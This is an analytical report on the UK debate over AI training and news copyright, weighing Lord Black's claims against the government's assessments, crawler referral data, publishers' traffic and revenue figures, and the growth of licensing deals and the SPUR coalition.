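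European officials have been trying to fill the gaps with a code of practice under the EU's AI Act, which commits signatories to using crawlers that follow robots.txt and to respecting reservations in a file's metadata. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect only in August 2025, six months after Lord Black's speech, and the Commission has since consulted on which other forms of reservation developers should recognise. The British government expects UK publishers to get some of the benefit, because a developer will probably run the same crawler everywhere. Even so, the EU's opt-out still needed a list of approved signals more than six years after its adoption, so it is poor evidence that Britain could have introduced one quickly.

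### What ministers had tested and assessed

Lord Vallance conceded much of the technical point. When Lord Foster of Bath asked what systems were available, Lord Vallance said there were some, though "they are not good enough yet but coming along very fast", according to extracts published by Parallel Parliament. He had some experience of the problem from chairing the Natural History Museum, which had tried to stop outsiders taking its data. He also repeated his promise not to go ahead until the tools were ready.

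Both men thought that an opt-out could not work with the tools of January 2025, but they differed on whether better tools were coming. The minister's promise was weak because he did not say what standard a system would have to meet or who would decide whether it had met it. Lord Foster had asked for an assurance that copyright owners would have a formal role in approving any system. He had also asked whether opt-outs for different kinds of work would start at different times. Lord Vallance agreed that a system had to work for creators as well as for others, but he did not offer them a role in the decision.

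Fourteen months later the government concluded that existing tools and standards "do not support all right holders' needs", and that there was considerable uncertainty about whether technology could make the opt-out work. This supported Lord Black's doubts more than the minister's optimism, although a lack of good tools in 2026 does not prove that nobody can make them. The government proposed to leave the development of tools mainly to the market, help industry agree on good practice, and keep the need for regulation under review.

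The argument over whether ministers had published an impact assessment was partly about what the term meant. The 22-page options assessment that Lord Vallance cited in reply to Lord Black described the likely effects of each option and compared the options on control for owners, access for developers and transparency about the use of works. The Regulatory Policy Committee's green rating was for the quality of the analysis and was not an endorsement of the policy.

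Lord Black did not define his term, but he seems to have wanted an estimate of what the opt-out would cost publishers, since he was speaking about the media in a debate about the effect on creators and the creative industries. The assessment contained no such estimate, and Lord Vallance said the consultation was partly meant to gather the data for one. Lord Black was wrong to suggest that ministers had published nothing, but his criticism stands because they had stated a preference for Option 3 before they could say how it would affect a newspaper's income. Even in March 2026, when they had the economic assessment that Parliament had demanded, ministers described their evidence on how copyright affects AI development in the UK as "limited and uncertain".

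### Google's summaries and Meta's terms

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, addressed the problem of Google's shared crawler separately from copyright reform. In January 2026 it proposed requiring Google to let publishers keep their articles out of AI search summaries while staying in the ordinary results, and to be more open about how it uses publishers' content in those summaries. In March, while the CMA was still consulting, ministers noted in their report that the transparency duty would not apply to other companies. Such a rule would limit what the dominant search engine may do with a page after its crawler has read it, which a text file cannot do. In his speech, Lord Black had singled out Google's summaries for their dependence on fresh news.

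A platform's terms could also override a publisher's refusal. In October 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave notice of new terms for business accounts, which newspapers use to post their stories. The terms authorised Meta to "index, cache, analyze, collect, retrieve, or crawl" the websites associated with an account, without payment, according to ABC News' *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (2026). A newspaper could have refused Meta's crawler in robots.txt and still given permission by keeping its Facebook page. Meta replied that the update was meant to collect accurate information about products for sale, "not about scraping news sites".

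*Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026) describes how the company retreated in stages. On 16 October it removed the word "train" and limited the use of scraped content to "advertising and business products". A week later it moved the terms' start date from 30 October to 20 November. Courts in Norway and Brazil issued preliminary injunctions, and on 5 November Meta took down the terms and postponed them indefinitely. Theo Bamber, who now runs the News Media Association, had accused Meta in an interview of "holding news publishers over a barrel" (Brooker, 2026, *Meta ‘holding publishers over a barrel’, says News Media Association chief*). At least two local papers, one Norwegian and one American, had announced they were leaving Meta's platforms.

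Despite the postponement, Meta's existing advertising terms still let it crawl advertisers' sites, including for training, according to Southern's *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (2026). On 30 October, the CMA (2026) opened an investigation into whether Meta is abusing a dominant position by giving businesses no choice over whether or how it uses their content. It will examine both the current and the postponed terms and gather evidence until January 2027, according to Rijo's *Meta faces UK probe over planned terms to use publishers' content* (2026). The News Media Association wanted the CMA to use its newer powers over digital markets, but these are limited for companies, such as Meta, that it has not designated as having strategic market status. The CMA will next consider candidates for designation in spring 2027.

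The episode supports Lord Black's view that publishers have little control in practice, but it gives less support to his preferred remedy. A law requiring consent in every case would not have stopped Meta from asking for that consent in its terms, and a local paper that depends on Facebook for readers would have found it hard to refuse. The Association of American Publishers argued that by writing the terms Meta had implicitly admitted that it needs permission, though they might equally have been a legal precaution. Publishers in Norway asked that Meta respect their reservations against scraping, and that any use of journalism in AI products require a separate, voluntary and paid agreement. The second demand deals with the pressure on publishers to agree, which neither an opt-out nor the existing law does.

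### The bill on bot identification

Damian Hinds's private member's bill targets crawlers that hide their identity. The Telegraph's editor and other newspaper executives asked the prime minister to support it. According to its long title in UK Parliament's *Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill* (2026), the bill would set up a register of the operators of certain automated software and place duties on them when they use other people's online material. Operators would also have to say how a website can contact them, according to Tobitt. In comments quoted by the law firm Wiggin, Bamber said that publishers could then see who was trying to get into their sites and "negotiate any access on their own terms".

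The bill would make steps two and three of a refusal much more reliable, since a publisher can block a crawler whose name and purpose it knows. An operator that already disguises its bots might not register them, especially if it is based abroad, although unregistered bots would be easier to treat as hostile. If an operator declared that one crawler served both search and AI, a newspaper would still have to accept both or refuse both. Baroness Kidron's first amendments would have required separate crawlers.

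The bill's second reading, when MPs first debate its principles, was due on 16 October 2026. It is unclear whether the debate took place. In June, Tobitt thought the bill was unlikely to become law without the government's backing, but said it could help shape other legislation.

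## Whether unpaid AI use threatens the press, and whether licensing would help

Lord Black's biggest claim was that the free press's survival was at stake. On 28 January 2025 he told peers that the Data Bill and the consultation would "either help it or kill it", and by May he was warning that AI could leave "only a husk", according to the speeches in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*.

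He reasoned that good reporting is expensive, and the advertising that used to pay for it has moved to search engines and social networks. Publishers were finding other sources of income when AI companies began to copy their articles without paying and to answer readers' questions themselves. A newspaper that loses those readers sells fewer adverts and subscriptions, so it employs fewer reporters. Eventually too few journalists are left to hold powerful people to account, and voters have to rely on "fake news and social media clickbait".

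Ministers accepted much of this. Baroness Twycross, the culture minister, told the Lords in July 2025 that newspapers "need the revenue they get from people going through their pages", according to Parallel Parliament (2025). She and Lord Black disagreed about how soon to act.

But the argument combines two uses of journalism that harm newspapers in different ways. A developer that trains a model on the Telegraph's archive may deprive the paper of a licence fee, whereas AI search summaries may reduce visits to its site. If the Telegraph reveals a minister's undeclared loan this morning, the story won't be in the training data of a model trained last year, but a search engine that fetches the page can give the story to people who would otherwise have clicked. The opt-out proposal was about training, while much of the lost traffic comes from summaries, and the government was unsure how far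 copyright restricts services that fetch pages to answer questions. The two uses are connected, because training helps make chatbots good enough to compete with newspapers. Still, a fall in visits from Google is poor evidence of what the opt-out would have done.

### The advertising and Cloudflare figures

According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Black said on 30 January that the UK advertising market was worth more than £36 billion in 2023, of which £14 billion went to Google's search service and less than 4% to news publishers. He gave no source for these figures. If they are right, publishers received at most about £1.4 billion, a tenth of what Google's search service received.

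That shows how weak the newspapers' position was before AI search summaries existed. Google introduced its version, AI Overviews, in 2024 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). Some of the £14 billion never belonged to the press. A plumber who pays to appear beside searches for "burst pipe" might have advertised in the local weekly thirty years ago, but probably not in the Telegraph.

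His other figure came from Cloudflare, the network company. On 7 July he said that for every 73,000 pages Anthropic's crawlers took "from news providers", publishers got a single referral, meaning one reader who followed a link back. Cloudflare had published a similar ratio, but for websites in general. Belson and Rhea explain in *The crawl before the fall… of referrals* that Cloudflare divides the number of pages a company's crawlers request by the number of page requests from people arriving from that company's sites. For Anthropic, the result was 70,900 to one in the week of 19 to 26 June 2025. Lord Black's number may have come from another week.

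Seven weeks after Lord Black spoke, Cloudflare's *A deeper look at AI crawlers* (2025) gave separate ratios for news sites. Anthropic's ratio was 2,500 to one for news sites and nearly 50,000 to one for all sites. If the same proportion held in June, its ratio for news sites was then about 3,500 to one, a twentieth of the figure he gave the House.

The ratios have also changed a great deal. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* reports that Anthropic's fell from 286,000:1 in January 2025 to 38,000:1 in July, partly because Anthropic sent more visitors. AI World's *Internet crawlers should give and take, by now they mostly take* (2026) reports that it was below 2,000:1 by June 2026. Google's was 9:1 in July 2025, according to Dataconomy, and about 5:1 in 2026, according to PPC Land.

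| Pages crawled per visitor sent back | News sites, August 2025 | All sites, summer 2025 | Most recent, all sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2,500 | nearly 50,000 | below 2,000 (June 2026) |
| OpenAI | 152 | 887 | 800 to 1,800 (range to June 2026) |
| Perplexity | 32.7 | 118 | – |
| Google | – | 9 | about 5 (2026) |

Even the corrected figures support Lord Black's general point, since a newspaper gains very little from one visitor for every 2,500 pages crawled. But Cloudflare can't see most visits that begin in a chatbot's phone or desktop app, so its ratios may be too high, and it doesn't know by how much. It also sells tools for blocking and charging crawlers, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem. The ratio also doesn't measure lost readers. Google sends far more visitors than all the AI companies together, so a modest fall in Google traffic can hurt a newspaper more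 than Anthropic's use of its pages.

### Publishers' traffic and income

Visits from Google search to more than 2,500 news sites fell by 33% worldwide between November 2024 and November 2025, and visits from Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles, fell by 21%. These figures, from the analytics company Chartbeat, appear in a Reuters Institute report summarised in the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*. The title refers to the fall that 280 media leaders expected over the next three years.

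The size of the fall depends on the starting month. Tobitt (2026), in *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025*, adds that search visits were down only 21% since May 2023. For both figures to be right, visits must have risen by about 18% between May 2023 and November 2024. That would make November 2024, the month of an American presidential election, unusually high, so part of the 33% fall may reflect the end of a busy period for news.

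British evidence is thinner. The Association of Online Publishers, a trade body, studied eight large UK groups and found that visits from Google search fell by 7.1% between the first and second quarters of 2025. The forecast in *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve* (Reeves, 2026) assumes that the same fall repeats every quarter until the autumn of 2027, but one quarter's change is very little to base that on. In November 2026, *Most major U.K. news publishers saw Google search visibility fall in 2026* (Owen, 2026) pointed to a further decline, but visibility is how prominently a site appears in search results, and a site can lose it for reasons unrelated to AI.

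DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, gave the most dramatic figure. It told the CMA that AI Overviews had cut the share of searchers who clicked through by as much as 89%. This is a worst case, and the company was asking a regulator to act. Google says total clicks have stayed "relatively stable". As Abu-Fadel reports them, the two statements don't directly conflict, because Google was describing the whole web. A Pew Research Center study found that people click less when a summary appears, so it is reasonable to think that summaries cause some of the loss.

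AI is not the only cause of the lost traffic. Social media and video networks have overtaken news organisations' own sites and apps as the most widely used way to get news, according to the Reuters Institute (2026). The share of people worldwide who use chatbots for news each week rose from 7% to 10% in a year, but it did not rise in the UK, Press Gazette reported. None of these sources measures how much of the lost traffic is due to AI.

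Income has held up better than visits. Tobitt (2026) reported in *'First tremors' of AI earthquake showing in digital revenue hit* that digital revenue at 13 UK publishers fell by 4.55% in the first quarter of 2026, after four quarters of growth. Yet 62% of them (presumably eight) were still growing. Display advertising rose by 5.06%, contrary to what one would expect from Lord Black's argument, while subscriptions rose by only 0.63%. The trade body suspected that AI had contributed to a fall in miscellaneous income and thought that a few vulnerable publishers were losing the most. With only 13 companies in the sample, one bad quarter at a large publisher could account for the whole decline.

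In May 2025 Lord Black said that many publications would not survive until ministers acted on transparency, which he expected them to do near the end of this Parliament. That could still happen, but the evidence so far suggests a squeeze that is badly hurting some publishers, and Axel Springer still valued the Telegraph's owner at $766 million.

### From lost income to lost scrutiny

Lord Black treated the survival of newspapers and the health of democracy as nearly the same thing. Lord McNally, a Liberal Democrat, was less sure. In the July exchange he read out a passage from that day's Daily Mail that called the Chancellor "another femme failure", and said the press also needed higher standards. This doesn't answer the economic argument, since the same newspaper can publish misogyny and expose corruption. But it does mean that some of the revenue newspapers lose would not have funded scrutiny.

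The damage would also vary by place. If one national newspaper closed, other papers and the BBC, which gets most of its money from the licence fee, would still report on Parliament, but a market town that lost its weekly might have no reporter present when the council decides to close the swimming pool. Lord Black's warning is most convincing for such towns, so whether licensing would save journalism depends heavily on whether the money would reach them.

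### Whether AI would consume itself

Lord Black also argued that AI companies would harm themselves. On 30 January he said that developers would use up the stock of public human writing between 2026 and 2032 and would then have to train on AI output. He compared AI to Erysichthon, the king in Greek myth who was so hungry that he ate himself.

He named no researchers, but the dates match a 2024 paper by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group. They estimated when, on existing trends, a single training set would be as large as all the public text people have written. Developers could still reuse that text afterwards. They also discussed ways to keep improving models after that point, including training on synthetic (AI-generated) data.

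His fear about AI output resembles a result that Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published in Nature in 2024. They trained a model on human text, then trained each later model on the previous one's output. Each model slightly under-represented rare material, and the next reproduced that error and added its own. After several rounds the output was badly degraded, which they called model collapse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed the same year that collapse depends on discarding the human text. When they added the synthetic data to the original data instead, the errors stopped building up.

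Developers are closer to the second case. They keep their human data and can check much of what they generate, for example by running code to see whether it works. The government noted in March 2026 that leading models were using more synthetic data and more of companies' own internal data. Models were still improving quickly in late 2026, within the period in which Lord Black said the data would run out. His prediction that synthetic data would "inevitably" degrade them looks wrong.

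The argument is much stronger when limited to fresh news, which synthetic data cannot supply. Somebody has to find out how the council voted last night before a search engine can report it, and Lord Black did say that Google's summaries depend on fresh reporting. An economic model by Yang and Zhang (2025), cited in the government's assessment, supports this. In their model, looser copyright improves AI without discouraging creators while existing data is plentiful, but holds back later progress when data is scarce, because fewer people produce new work. News is always scarce in this sense because it goes out of date so fast.

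### The licensing market

Lord Black said he supported the Kidron amendments "not because I am anti-AI", and two days later he said "we are all pro AI". Under his remedy, which was meant to suit both sides, publishers would know what AI companies copied, control how it was used and be paid fairly. This would turn what he called "an embryonic licensing market" into a dynamic one.

The licensing market has grown considerably since then, without the law he wanted. *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that OpenAI has signed about 20 deals with publishers and faces a similar number of lawsuits. Google says that about 400 publishers, including the Financial Times, are in its licensing pilot. The sums vary widely. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) lists a Meta deal with News Corp worth up to $50 million a year, and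 OpenAI deals with two Indian newspaper groups reportedly worth about $5 million and $3 million a year.

Lord Black predicted that the risk of being sued would make developers pay. The Brazilian newspaper Folha's case offers some support for this, since it sued OpenAI and then settled by signing an agreement with it. But litigation is slow, which gives an advantage to companies that can afford to wait years for a result. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and the case had still not reached trial in October 2026. Newer claimants include USA Today's owner and more than 30 American local newspaper companies with 400 titles between them. Canadian publishers are suing Anthropic.

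Publishers have also begun to organise. The Guardian, the Financial Times, the Telegraph, the BBC and Sky News launched the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition, or SPUR, in February 2026. By October it had more than 80 members in over 20 countries, according to The Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026). *Daily Mail joins the coalition of publishers taking on AI news scrapers* (Owen, 2026) reports that the Daily Mail's owner joined SPUR's board in November. SPUR has published a standard for how AI systems should record and report their use of articles, but it doesn't itself pay anyone. The standard is a voluntary version of the transparency Lord Black wanted Parliament to impose, and AI companies have a cheaper alternative to adopting it. *SPUR releases AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board* (Abu-Fadel,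 2026) describes how a company can use free credits from a scraping service to get the same articles in much less time than negotiating would take.

Small titles have gained a voice on licensing, but there is less sign that they are being paid. The Independent Community News Network, which represents 120 local and independent publishers, joined SPUR in October, according to *AI doesn't adhere to borders* (Granger, 2026). Some regional papers may benefit from having a large owner, since Reach, which publishes many of them, has signed with Google. For an independent weekly, the difficulty is price. Its swimming pool story is unique, which ought to help it bargain, but few people outside the town will ask a chatbot about it. Cloudflare's new scheme, which has tied payments to citations since July 2026, would presumably pay very little for such a story.

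A group of 31 UK websites has added terms that charge AI companies, typically £500 an article, for unauthorised scraping. The group plans to take unpaid bills to the county court, where starting a claim costs about £50. Ponsford (2026), in *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping*, reports that the campaigners think publishers can easily prove copying by questioning the chatbot. That seems optimistic, because the chatbot may have learned the story from another site. A court would also have to accept that a crawler can agree to a contract by loading a page.

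Lord Black's commercial interest does not make licensing the wrong remedy, but the Telegraph would expect to do better from it than most of the local papers he invoked, because it is large enough to negotiate directly or sue. A licensing market could therefore succeed for the Telegraph and still leave market towns without a reporter.

### The case for an exception

AI companies argue that British law can't make them pay for training done in America. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economic impact assessment Parliament had demanded, says officials knew of no leading general-purpose model trained in UK data centres. Requiring licences in the UK may therefore bring newspapers nothing and keep the investment and jobs abroad. The UK's share of notable new models fell from about 11% in 2010–14 to 3% in 2020–24, and to zero in 2025.

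Licensing would also be expensive, because AI developers would have to pay lawyers to negotiate for billions of items, as well as the fees themselves. Google can afford that but a British start-up probably can't, so strict licensing could protect the companies Lord Black wanted to restrain. The possible gains from AI are also much larger than any likely licensing income. Using figures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the government estimated that adopting AI across the economy would bring benefits of £55 billion to £140 billion in 2030, though it called the estimates highly uncertain.

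*Rebooting Copyright* (2025), a Tony Blair Institute paper, supported an exception with an opt-out. It argued that tighter British rules would be hard to enforce and would push AI development abroad, and it compared a model learning from open web pages to a professional who reads them and profits from the knowledge. The comparison has some merit, since copyright has never stopped a reader from using facts. But a human reader doesn't copy the entire archive first, or answer millions of people who might otherwise have visited the newspaper.

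Publishers reply that copyright is not what holds British AI back. Copyright Agency's *New UK report finds tech companies’ economic modelling defective* (2026) summarises a review of three reports that supporters of an exception wrote. According to the review, the reports wrongly treated copyright as the main obstacle, ahead of skills, computing power and energy, and ignored the growing licensing market. Copyright Agency, like the technology companies, is not neutral, because it collects fees for copyright owners.

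The government's evidence partly supports the publishers. The government accepted that computing power and energy costs may also explain the decline in British models, and cited a survey in which only about 1% of businesses said copyright risks were stopping or delaying their use of AI. It also estimated that the global market for training data was worth £2.2 billion, about 1% of investment in AI in 2024. But developers took much of their data without paying, so the figure doesn't measure what a full set of licences would cost.

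Keeping the existing law doesn't put the £55 billion to £140 billion at risk either, because British firms can go on using models trained abroad. A law that made developers withdraw those models would put it at risk. Option 1 might do that, and so might the January version of the Kidron amendments, which Lord Black backed. Meta cancelled the European release of one model in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation. But the assessment said that developers had not pulled models out of the EU in response to its transparency rules. In a survey commissioned by the technology industry, 83% of respondents from the UK's AI sector thought a disclosure rule would probably delay new services.

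The assessment described these effects but could not estimate the monetary costs or benefits of any of the four options, and it did not identify a preferred option. Because so much depended on other countries, it compared the options under two scenarios. In one, developers continue to train abroad without paying for public web pages, and a British opt-out makes little difference to publishers' income. In the other, foreign court rulings or better blocking tools lead to more licensing, and the opt-out could cost publishers some of that income.

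It did find about 14 major licensing deals in 2024 involving content companies with UK-based parents, all with just four American AI companies. Most reported deals were between large companies, their full terms were rarely public, and it was often unclear whether freelancers or small contractors received anything. The government has commissioned research on creative businesses' experience of AI licensing, to help it work out how to measure the effects of changing the law.
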